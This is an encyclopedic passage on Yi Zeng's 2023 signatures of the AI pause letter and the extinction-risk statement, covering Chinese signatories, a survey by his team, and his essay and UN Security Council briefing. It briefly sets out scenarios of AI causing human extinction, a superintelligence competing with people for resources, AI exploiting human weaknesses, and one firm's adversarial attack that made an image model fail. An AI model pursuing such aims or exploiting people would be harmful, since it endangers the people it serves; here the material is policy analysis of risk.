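# Chinese Academy of Sciences signatories of the 2023 AI pause letter and AI extinction statement

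## The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Yi Zeng

Yi Zeng (曾毅, or Zeng Yi in Chinese name order) is a Chinese artificial intelligence researcher who signed two public warnings about advanced AI in 2023. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (the pause letter), an open letter published in March, asked for a six-month pause. The "Statement on AI Risk" (the extinction statement), published on 30 May, was a single sentence on the risk of human extinction. At the time, Zeng was a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), China's national science academy. He is the CAS researcher who signed both documents, and he did so as an individual, while the academy itself signed neither.

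The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit whose president and co-founder is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that works to reduce society-wide risks from AI, published the extinction statement, titled *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatory list gives Zeng's professorship and his laboratory at the Institute of Automation. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also mentions both of his signatures. MIRI is an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks).

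### The academy and its Institute of Automation

The government of the People's Republic set up CAS in November 1949, a month after the republic was founded. CAS answers directly to the State Council, China's cabinet, which appoints its president. Like the Royal Society in London, CAS has a membership of eminent scientists who elect one another, but it is mainly an employer. It runs more than a hundred research institutes across the country and trains their graduate students at its own university, the University of CAS. Most of the funding is public, and Communist Party committees work alongside the scientific management, as they do in Chinese universities.

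CAS does research and advises the government on science, but it is not a regulator. Ministries and agencies, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China, have the power to approve or forbid AI services.

The Institute of Automation, in Beijing, dates from 1956. It began with automatic control and has since moved heavily into pattern recognition, computer vision, language processing, robotics and brain-inspired computing. It also builds large models, including Zidong Taichu, which it released in 2021 and which handles text, images and speech. Because the institute had a stake in large models, it seems very unlikely that one professor's signature meant the institute endorsed a pause on them.

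### A personal signature and an institutional one

Organisers of open letters print a signatory's title and employer to identify the person, usually without involving the employer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers verified signatories by email or through personal contact. That check can confirm that Zeng agreed to the statement, but not that anyone at CAS approved it, and the director of one laboratory has no authority to commit the whole academy. Anca Dragan's entry on the same list gives her post at UC Berkeley, and nobody takes it as the university's position.

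In an example from Zeng's own career, several institutions, including the Institute of Automation, endorsed the 2019 Beijing AI Principles under their own names. Neither of the 2023 documents lists CAS as an institutional endorser.

In November 2026 Zeng co-led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, the organisation behind China's annual internet summit in Wuzhen. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tsinghua University, but according to an explanatory note at the front, the conclusions "do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country".

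Still, the affiliation has some relevance, most obviously as evidence of expertise. Zeng's title identifies him as a working AI scientist with a laboratory, so his opinion on what AI might do is at least informed.

There is also a political reason, but it is much weaker. A CAS professor works for the state, and one who also sits on government committees has something to lose. Zeng signed two foreign petitions, which suggests he expected no trouble for doing so. On 4 June 2023 he defended both in an essay for the *Global Times*, an English-language newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*. The essay is also available from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*. He received further appointments in China in the following years. All this fits a government that tolerated his view, but it doesn't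 show whether the government shared that view or simply found it useful to have a well-known scientist in foreign discussions of AI safety.

### From brain-inspired AI to AI ethics

Zeng was born in 1982 and joined the Institute of Automation in 2012, where he rose from assistant to full researcher, according to the entry *曾毅* in Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. He mainly studies brain-inspired AI, the attempt to build computing systems on principles taken from the brain. Much of his laboratory's work uses spiking neural networks. Each unit in an ordinary neural network passes a number to the next layer, whereas a unit in a spiking network accumulates input over time and sends a brief pulse when the total crosses a threshold, roughly as a nerve cell does. The timing of the pulses can therefore carry information. The laboratory's software platform for these models is called BrainCog.

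According to the encyclopedia entry, the human brain is the only known system that coordinates perception, reasoning, decision-making and language and keeps working stably for decades. The programme's rationale is that the brain's principles therefore offer an important route to human-level AI and eventually to AI beyond it. The same passage calls for full attention to risk, safety and ethics along the way. Zeng, who signed the extinction statement, was thus working towards human-level AI himself and had a professional interest in achieving it.

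Zeng gained more CAS titles as his work grew. *Yi Zeng*, a page by his laboratory, BrainCog, also lists him as a principal investigator at the academy's centre for brain science and intelligence technology and as a professor in the University of CAS's schools of Future Technology and Humanities. The organisers of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, list him as deputy director of a CAS research centre for brain-inspired intelligence.

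Zeng's chair in humanities reflects his other line of work, AI ethics. On 25 May 2019 a team he led published the Beijing AI Principles. The lead institution was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the science ministry and the city government. Zeng headed a centre for AI ethics and sustainable development there. Peking University, Tsinghua University and two CAS institutes joined the academy, along with an industry league that included China's largest internet companies.

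The fifteen principles cover research and development, use, and governance. Most of them also appear in dozens of similar codes: AI should serve humanity, developers should control risks, users should give informed consent. Two are more relevant to what Zeng signed four years later. One calls for cooperation across borders and disciplines to avoid a harmful race in AI. The other encourages continuing research into the risks of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The principles are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. But they show that Zeng's concern with superintelligence predates the two Western documents, and that Chinese institutions had already endorsed a mild version of it.

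Zeng also directed two centres in this field by the time he signed. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance is part of the Institute of Automation. The Center for Long-term AI, which he founded, studies the longer-term prospects and risks of AI.

### Research posts and advisory seats

Zeng's biographies list his research jobs and committee seats together, which can make him look more like an official than he is. The table separates them, using the byline of his June 2023 essay and later profiles. The fullest of these profiles is *Professor Yi Zeng*, from the British research programme Responsible AI UK (RAI UK).

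| Post | Kind | In spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor and laboratory director, Institute of Automation, CAS | Research | Held |
| Director, International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance | Research | Held |
| Director, Center for Long-term AI | Research | Held |
| Member, National Governance Committee of New Generation AI, China | Advisory | Held |
| Member, UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on AI ethics | Advisory | Held |
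| Member, World Health Organization expert group on AI ethics in health | Advisory | Held |
| Member, AI ethics sub-committee of China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee | Advisory | Start date unclear |
| Member, UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI | Advisory | Not yet; the UN announced the body in October 2023 |
| Dean, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Research management | Not yet |

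None of these posts gives Zeng the power to decide policy. The National Governance Committee, the closest of them to the Chinese government, is a panel of experts that the Ministry of Science and Technology set up in 2019. It published governance principles in 2019 and a code of ethical norms in 2021. Other bodies issue binding rules. For example, the Cyberspace Administration and six other departments issued China's July 2023 measures regulating generative AI services.

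Translation adds to the confusion. RAI UK calls Zeng a "board member" of the two Chinese committees, which may suggest a company board with binding votes. His own June 2023 byline uses "member", which is closer to the Chinese term.

UNESCO's arrangement was similar. The expert group drafted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which the member states then negotiated and adopted in November 2021. The recommendation does not bind them. Members of such a group gain access and help write the first draft, which can matter a good deal, but Zeng's titles don't show how much it mattered in his case.

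### Where Zeng works now

By April 2025 Zeng was also founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a speaker profile from the Singapore Conference on AI, lists this post alongside his professorship at the Institute of Automation. He was also founding director of a Beijing laboratory for "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI systems that are more capable than people in line with human intentions. Despite its short name, Beijing-AISI is separate from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute.

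Zeng was still affiliated with CAS in February 2026, when *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presented a framework for testing AI models for severe risks. He is the paper's last author, and his five affiliations include the University of CAS and the BrainCog laboratory at the Institute of Automation.

By the summer his title had changed. On 4 July 2026 the Chinese news site Guancha reported on a speech he gave at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, under a headline about the persistent risk that AI will replace humans and drive them extinct. The report, 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), describes him as Wu Yuzhang Chair Professor at the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence of Renmin University of China and as dean of the Beijing institute, and does not mention CAS. Three weeks later *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*, by the China News Service reporters 招, 刘 and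 孔 (2026), gave only his Renmin title. ScienceNet, a science news site that CAS co-sponsors, reposted their report without adding a CAS position.

The November sources also place Zeng at Renmin University. 邢 (2026), in *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”*, an interview from the Wuzhen summit, again describes Zeng as holding the Renmin chair and as chairing the World Internet Conference's AI committee. The World Internet Conference report lists Zeng under Renmin University and Beijing-AISI. Its omission of CAS is stronger evidence than a journalist's would be, because its editors listed four other members of the writing group under the University of CAS but did not list Zeng there.

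The one piece of evidence to the contrary is that MIRI's July 2026 edition still describes Zeng as director of a centre at CAS. This is weak evidence about his job in July, because the description introduces a briefing he gave to the UN Security Council in 2023 and its wording is unchanged from the April edition.

It is unclear whether or when Zeng left CAS entirely, since none of these sources mentions a departure. Renmin most likely became his main employer between February and July 2026, but neither date is firm. He may have moved before February, because scientists often publish under the affiliation they had when they did the work. Chinese professors can also hold joint appointments, so he may still have a post at CAS alongside his chair at Renmin. Anyone citing the two signatures can safely write that Zeng was at CAS when he signed, but the present tense may be wrong.

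## The March 2023 letter asking for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, which the US company OpenAI had released earlier in March 2023, was a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

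During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research. In its answers to critics, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023), FLI conceded that all this would take longer than six months.

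FLI asked developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which it thought very few of them could train. It did not ask them to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that the letter did not specify what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. FLI replied that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some limit, but it did not propose a number.

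### Why Zeng signed

The best evidence that Zeng signed the letter is an interview in which he explains his reasons, Shen Qiusha's *对话曾毅* (2023). The Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao* published it on 12 May 2023 and named him as a signatory. A MIRI memo from three years later also lists his signature, but it cites only FLI's page.

Zeng told Shen that companies were all building large models while few of them talked about preventing the risks. He said such models could turn a potential risk into an actual one within weeks, and that developers were experimenting too early and too aggressively. He therefore thought a six-month pause was necessary but not sufficient. Six months of preparation would be much better than none, he said, but too short to think the risks through and guard against them. He also said AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change.

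Zeng called current AI an information-processing tool that only looks intelligent and has no real understanding, so his concerns did not depend on GPT-4 being close to human intelligence. He worried about false but convincing information, and about people handing decisions to a tool that cannot bear responsibility for them. He proposed ethical rules and legislation, backed by technical methods to implement them.

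The letter asks whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace humans, a subject Zeng had worked on for years but did not raise in this interview. FLI staff wrote the letter with advice from AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and from the heads of several non-profits. FLI says the other signatories first learned of it when asked to sign. Zeng's own words are therefore a better guide to his views in spring 2023 than the letter is.

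### Other CAS names, and some false ones

It is harder to establish whether anyone else from CAS signed. A careers blog copied 1,341 early entries under the title *List of Signatories in the Letter*, and none lists CAS as an affiliation. Five list other mainland Chinese institutions: Wuhan University, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Zhejiang Lab.

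The blog's copy includes only about 4% of the 31,810 signatures on FLI's counter in August 2026, so CAS researchers could easily be among the rest. Zeng signed the letter but is missing from the copy, so a name's absence is weak evidence that the person didn't sign. The copy is also unofficial and can't be used to date his signature. It lists several people more than once and attaches a retired US senator's biography to another man's name.

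FLI's own list had worse problems at first. The letter is dated 22 March, but FLI had shared it under embargo and planned to publish it widely a week later. Someone circulated it on social media early, and pranksters began adding names. In a LessWrong forum thread titled *FLI open letter*, commenters quoted an entry for Xi Jinping that misspelled "People's Republic of China" and listed several of his foreign decorations. The list also briefly included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly said he did not support the letter.

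The commenters blamed FLI's procedure, which was to put names online automatically and delete false ones as it noticed them. One commenter had helped run an earlier petition whose organisers read every name before adding it, which delayed signatures by an hour or two but kept out a number of fakes.

In *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Gorrell describes asking FLI about the names of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates. Anthony Aguirre of FLI replied that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared too. FLI stopped displaying new signatures so that its checks could catch up, leaving just over 1,100 on display.

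The backlog may explain why early counts differ. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) gave a total of more than 1,800 signatures on 31 March, while FLI claimed in answers of the same date that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now says that every published signature passes an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by its vetting team. It marks a signature as "verified" only after contacting the person directly or finding a public declaration. An email check alone shows only that somebody controls an address. In March 2023, FLI vouched specifically for the names at the top of the list. For a Chinese academic further down, an interview is much better evidence of signing than the entry on the list.

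### What other Chinese signatories said

Several signatories gave interviews in April 2023 for the South China Morning Post article *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. They had signed the letter for quite different reasons. Communications Today, an Indian trade magazine, reprinted a fuller text of the article as *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*.

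Hengjin Cai, a professor at Wuhan University's AI research institute, was closest to FLI's fear of losing control. He thought AI was advancing so fast that it would outgrow people's imagination in a couple of years rather than decades, and that they could not simply pray for a stronger AI to be compassionate and inherit only humanity's good side. He wanted to use the remaining time to evolve alongside AI in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) and coach it to be good, a remedy that had little to do with audits.

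Yizhe Zhang, an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, signed because he hoped for a better system for coordinating large companies' work on language models. He expected GPT-4 and its successors to raise productivity and cost many people their jobs. He also said he did not agree with everything in the letter, though the article does not record which parts he disagreed with. FLI said in its answers to critics that it had no objection to partial agreement, so a signature does not show agreement with every clause.

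Yaxiong Zhao, a former Amazon employee who ran the software start-up Tricorder Observability, wanted more scrutiny of AI's security risks. He thought it was dangerous that people were using ChatGPT to grade research papers about chatbots, because this already let AI judge human work.

Alfonso Ngan, a materials scientist and associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, talked mainly about teaching. His university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it decided its policy on homework and assessment. The university's pause applied to using an existing product, which FLI had expressly left out of its request.

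### How Chinese companies responded

The large technology companies opposed a pause. On 30 March, a day after the letter became public, iFlytek's senior vice-president Du Lan told the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, that her company did not want GPT-4 technology to stop or slow down. She said technical advances could not be reversed, but developers should work harder to make AI safe and controllable. At the same event, Baidu's executive vice-president Shen Dou urged Chinese companies to act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much. China Daily (2023) reported both remarks.

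Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, replied to the letter on the social media platform Weibo. *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry* (Liu, 2023) reports that he argued the greatest risk to security was failing to develop such models. He also said Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4, so it was too early for them to worry about the dangers.

Zhou's estimate weakens his objection. The letter covered only systems beyond GPT-4, so if he was right, a six-month pause would not have interrupted any Chinese training runs. It would have held back OpenAI while its Chinese competitors closed perhaps a quarter of the gap. The companies may have disliked the precedent more than the six months. They also had products to protect. Baidu had just launched its chatbot Ernie Bot, iFlytek was developing a model, and 360 had already shown its own work. The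 companies of two signatories, Zhao and Yongli Chen, sold cloud software and services for connected devices, so a pause would have hurt them much less.

Zhang Weiqiang of RealAI, a smaller company spun off from Tsinghua, was more cautious but did not ask for a pause. He told Shen that market competition was good for the industry but that large models had inherent safety weaknesses. RealAI had recently made Meta's image-segmentation model fail by adding a few deliberately misleading inputs. The company sells safety testing and tools for detecting AI-generated content, so it too had a commercial interest in its answer.

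State-run newspapers printed both views, so they were not following a settled official line on the letter that week, if there was one. Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) quoted Zhou at length, along with Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher at Shanghai Jiaotong University who opposed any halt to technological progress. Four days later, China Daily's opinion column *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) called for a suspension as the only way to keep high-tech systems under control.

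### The survey by Zeng's team

Zeng's two centres, CLAI and CAIEG, put the question to a wider group through an anonymous online questionnaire, which 566 people had answered by 4 April 2023. Zeng and three colleagues published the results as *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"*. The headcounts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Position | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
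| Pause training of systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all large-model research for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Do not believe a pause would work | 29.51% | 167 |
| Remainder, not explained | 6.88% | 39 |

The paper adds the first two rows together and compares 33.04% in favour with 30.57% against, a lead of 14 people. This comparison leaves out the respondents who thought a pause would not work. Counting them as opponents brings the total against to 60%. Neither grouping is obviously right, since someone can like the idea of a pause and still expect it to fail.

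Supporters of a pause worried about opaque models, misuse, unemployment, weak regulation and threats to human existence. Opponents argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, that nobody would actually stop, or that large models were overrated. Respondents in psychology, health and the humanities supported a pause more often than those in AI and computer science.

Most of the 187 respondents who supported a pause also thought continued work on large models would be good for society. Of all respondents, 86.04% held this view and 79 did not. Even if all 79 supported a pause, at least 108 of the supporters must have thought continued work would be good.

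The team's strongest result was on another question, whether an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in "social services". Of all respondents, 90.81% said yes, as did 82.66% of those who opposed the pause. The team concludes that respondents see such frameworks as the key to solving the problem. This is too strong, because the question left out what a framework would require or cost, and it is easy to agree to safety rules in the abstract.

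The paper first gives 45.71% as the share of the pause's opponents who worked on large models, and later as the share of people working on large models who opposed the pause. The second is almost certainly correct. There were 173 opponents, and no whole number of people out of 173 comes to 45.71%. But 32 out of 70 does, and 57 out of 70 gives 81.43%, the published share of large-model practitioners who wanted mandatory frameworks, so there were probably 70 practitioners. The paper also gives 0.15% as the share of participants who held one opinion, which would be less than one person.

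Some other groups were even smaller. The published percentages for psychologists and cognitive scientists would fit a group of 17, so their unanimous support for mandatory frameworks may not mean much.

The sample is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because people chose whether to answer and the team does not explain how it found them. Before taking part, 92.05% already knew about "giant AI models", so they were not typical of the Chinese public. Zeng, who led the team, had also signed the letter, and his centres work on the kind of framework that was popular with respondents. If the questionnaire circulated mainly among people who followed the team's work, it probably overstated support for both the pause and the frameworks. However, the team reported that only a third of respondents backed the letter, which counts against deliberate slant.

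A later survey by other researchers found similar optimism. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Students at two elite universities are not a national sample either, but they are a different group from the earlier respondents, and neither researcher had signed the letter.

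## The May 2023 statement on extinction risk

The second document that Zeng signed is a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The pause letter had named a threshold (GPT-4), a period (six months) and the people who should act. The statement includes none of these and proposes no specific action.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, deliberately kept the statement short. He told the New York Times that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message (Roose, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). He hoped that a short text would unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies. On the statement's page, the center says it also aims to let experts who worry about the most severe risks see how many others do too.

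The statement places the risk of extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, without ranking the three risks or giving a probability for any of them. The Center for AI Safety's press release went further, with a headline that put the AI risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

### Signing one document but not the other

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Bengio signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, Hinton signed only the statement, and LeCun signed neither.

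According to Shen, Hinton had said in early May that the danger was serious and fairly near but that the idea of stopping AI development was naive. He also had a simpler reason for not signing the pause letter in March, because he still worked for Google and was avoiding criticism of any company, as Meyer noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). Not signing the letter is therefore weak evidence of how large a person thought the risk was.

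Sam Altman of OpenAI had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he signed the statement, which does not call for a pause. Meyer suspected that the statement's lack of detail attracted company heads, because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. The wording allows a chief executive to sign and then start a larger training run.

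Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, by contrast, signed only the pause letter. This is also consistent, since people can want a pause because of unemployment or disinformation and still doubt that AI will kill everyone. The Chinese signatories fit this pattern. Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University, who had backed the pause for fear of losing control of AI, later signed the statement too. Yizhe Zhang, Yaxiong Zhao and Alfonso Ngan, who had given more everyday reasons for a pause, are not on an October 2024 copy of the statement's list of signatories.

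Someone who signed both documents endorsed the letter's call for a six-month pause and the statement's view of the stakes, but not the claim that the pause would prevent extinction. Zeng's second signature added something new, because in his May interview he had justified the pause without mentioning extinction. The second signature also makes it much less likely that his name was forged or that he signed carelessly, since two organisations collected the names separately and he defended both documents in print.

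### Zeng's entry and the other names from China

The Center for AI Safety lists Zeng under "AI Scientists" as "Professor and Director of Brain-inspired Cognitive AI Lab" at the "Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences". He probably supplied this wording himself, since the byline of his June essay also uses it. The byline also includes his ethics centre and his seat on a government advisory committee, which the entry omits.

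The table lists signatories affiliated with an organization in mainland China or a company that operates there. It excludes scholars at Hong Kong universities.

| Name | Affiliation on the list | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng | Institute of Automation, CAS | 31 May 2023 |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | 31 May 2023 |
| Xianyuan Zhan | Tsinghua University | 31 May 2023 |
| Brian Tse | Concordia AI | 31 May 2023 |
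| Jianyi Zhang | Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | Mid-2024 |
| Alvin Wang Graylin | HTC | Mid-2024 |
| Hongwei Qin | SenseTime | Mid-2024 |
| Hongyi Zhang | ByteDance | Mid-2024 |
| Hengjin Cai | Wuhan University | October 2024 |

Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, where Zhan also works. Jianyi Zhang's college belongs to the General Office of the Communist Party's Central Committee and trains staff for secure communications. His employer is therefore closer to the party leadership than Zeng's, although Zeng gets nearly all the attention. Graylin was China president of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics company, so "China-based" describes him better than "Chinese". Hongyi Zhang's entry lists his employer but not the country he works in.

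On 31 May 2023 TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhan and Zeng, among more than 370 signatories. An archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's list from the same day confirms this count for academics at mainland institutions. TechNode left out Tse, who runs a Beijing social enterprise on AI safety and whose name was much further down the list. The other five joined later. A printout of the center's page from about mid-2024 includes Jianyi Zhang, Graylin, Qin and Hongyi Zhang.

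The Center's current page shows only about fifty names, yet five of the nine are among them, because the organisers don't sort the list by date or name. In the first days, Ya-Qin Zhang was seventh, Zeng twelfth and Zhan thirteenth. Zhan, an assistant professor, was nine places above Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The organisers later put Graylin and Jianyi Zhang close behind Zhan. They very likely wanted readers to see Chinese names, and anyone who judges the Chinese share from the top of the page will overestimate it. The October 2024 copy has roughly 650 names, of which the nine in the table make up about 1.4%.

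Zeng's is the only CAS affiliation in that copy, among the names the organisers chose to display prominently. Cai's entry mentions the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a separate learned society with a similar name. The copy ends at a button for loading more names, so another CAS researcher could conceivably be further down the list.

### The press release and the first news stories

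The press release of 30 May names Hinton, Bengio, Altman and about a dozen others. It mentions the Chinese signatories only as "AI professors from Chinese universities", in a list of groups. The phrase describes the two Tsinghua academics more accurately than Zeng, whose entry gives a research institute as the affiliation.

Most first-day reporting followed the release. The Decoder's *Existential risk* reprinted its list and referred to leading AI scientists "in the U.S. and China". Insurance Journal's *Top AI CEOs, Experts Raise ‘Risk of Extinction’ From AI* (2023), a reprint of a Reuters story, described professors from institutions ranging from Harvard to Tsinghua. Roose in the New York Times, Meyer in Fortune and Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press named no Chinese signatory. They focused on the heads of AI companies warning about their own products, and China had little part in their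 coverage.

TechNode was the exception, naming Zeng and his institute and mentioning a 2020 paper he had co-written on barriers to cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics. Two of his British-based co-authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone, were also early signatories. Zeng may well have heard of the statement through colleagues like them, which would make his signature less surprising.

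### Zeng's essay in the Global Times

Zeng explained why he signed within a week, in a Global Times essay on 4 June. The newspaper ran it under a headline calling for urgent global regulation, but the version from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance has "healthy development" in its title, which is closer to what he argues.

Zeng begins by denying that either document is "aimed at impeding the development of AI". He writes that both are meant to find a path to steady and healthy development. That is true of the statement, which contains no call to stop anything, but it is a generous description of the pause letter, since a six-month stop would have impeded the largest training runs. He doesn't mention the six months, though he had called them necessary three weeks earlier.

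Zeng argues that because AI could affect everyone, everyone has a right to know the risks, and developers must ensure that their systems do not threaten human existence, or at least make this as unlikely as they can. He concedes that only a minority has signed. He expects the majority to follow once a few people have stepped forward, but offers no evidence for this.

Zeng defends comparing the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war on the grounds that all three are hard to predict accurately, reach widely, concern the whole of humanity and can kill on a large scale. These shared features explain why governments might handle the three in similar ways. They don't show that the risk from AI is as large as the other two, and Zeng does not say that it is.

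The main part of the essay separates long-term from short-term AI. In the long term, a superintelligence might regard people much as people regard ants, and compete with them for resources. Zeng thinks research that starts now might deal with this in time. He is more worried about short-term AI, which could threaten human survival without ever reaching human-level intelligence. He gives several ways this might happen:

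- A system makes an error that no person would predict. It has no idea what life and death are, so it cannot recognise that an operation endangers people, and they may not notice in time.
- AI exploits human weaknesses by feeding hostility, prejudice and misunderstanding.
- Autonomous weapons kill people, who are physically very weak by comparison.
- People misuse AI deliberately, and networks spread the damage around the world.

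This differs from the organisers' account of the statement. Hendrycks told O'Brien that nobody was saying GPT-4 or ChatGPT caused such concerns today, and that the aim was to act before the danger arrived. Zeng considered systems without real understanding the more pressing danger. Sceptics often cite that lack of understanding as a reason not to worry about extinction, but Zeng saw it as part of the reason to worry. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped to promote the statement, made the compatible point that AI need not be self-aware or set its own goals to threaten humanity.

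In the short-term argument, Zeng makes a good case that ignorant machines can do serious harm, but a weaker one that they could cause extinction. An error can endanger everyone only if people have given the system control over something that can kill on that scale, or if the error sets off a chain of human decisions that can. The essay's only example of such control is autonomous weapons.

In this essay, Zeng proposes only safety measures to accompany development. He wants developers to build and release safety solutions, researchers to put systems through extreme stress tests, and all countries to join a Global AI Safety Committee. He does not call for a pause here, so the May interview is the better source for his support of one.

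Zeng presented the statement's words about extinction in the Global Times as a concern of all humankind, but the newspaper did not adopt his view. Ten days later it ran an opinion piece, *Be wary of AI regulation turning into a new tool for hegemony* (2023), that attributed the same words to Britain, the United States and Europe and accused them of trying to write AI rules ahead of China.

### The briefing to the Security Council

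On 18 July 2023 Zeng spoke at the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. Britain held the presidency and had invited two outside experts, Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the US company Anthropic. The verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2023), identifies Zeng by his institute, but he told the Council he was giving "my personal view". China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke separately for the government.

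Zeng repeated that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. For the near term, he again pointed to human weaknesses that AI could exploit. His long-term argument had shifted since June from competition for resources to motive. He now said that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. His team's preliminary research suggested that people might have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. He did not explain in the briefing how this would influence a superintelligence. The idea seems to be that a machine that learns from human conduct should have better conduct to learn from.

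Zeng was more concrete about human control, and supplied some of what the essay had lacked. He said humans should make the final decision on using nuclear weapons and have adequate control, in practice, over every AI-enabled weapon. He wanted designers to avoid giving operators more information than anyone can process, because an overloaded operator is nominally in charge but cannot really judge the system's recommendations. He also opposed using AI to conduct negotiations between countries, because it might amplify deception and distrust until they led to catastrophe. These examples show how a system that understands nothing could still contribute to a very large disaster if people connect it to weapons and governments.

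For Zeng, keeping control of AI also meant not mistaking it for a person. He objected to chatbots that write "I think" or "I suggest" because, in his view, there is no "I" in the model. He repeated his warning from May against letting AI make decisions for people.

The UN press office's *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* puts the near-term argument in its opening summary and superintelligence further down. Zeng's own published text, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), is slightly starker than the official record. It refers to AI "replacing" humankind as well as causing its extinction, while the record omits the word "replacing".

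Zeng spent much of the briefing calling for more use of AI, including to detect disinformation, defend networks and help people find what their cultures have in common. He complained that most work on AI for sustainable development went into education and health, and little into biodiversity, climate or peace. In May he had told Shen that this was because education and health offer clearer economic returns.

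He asked the Council itself for a working group of experts on AI, peace and security, and he wanted the UN to play the central role in a global framework. He did not ask for a pause in training or mention the March letter. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, Ambassador Zhang Jun said in his speech that he wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". But that is a demand for systems that people can switch off, which a government can make without slowing its own AI development.

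## What commentators read into the Chinese signatures

Commentators have drawn three conclusions from Zeng's signatures and the others from China. The first is that some senior Chinese scientists fear severe harm from the most capable AI systems, including loss of human control. The second is that this fear was spreading among Chinese researchers. The third and broadest is that the Chinese state shares the fear or would cooperate with other countries to reduce the risk. A signature is direct evidence only about the person who signed, so the second and third conclusions depend on other evidence, much of it from after 2023.

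### What the scientists themselves believe

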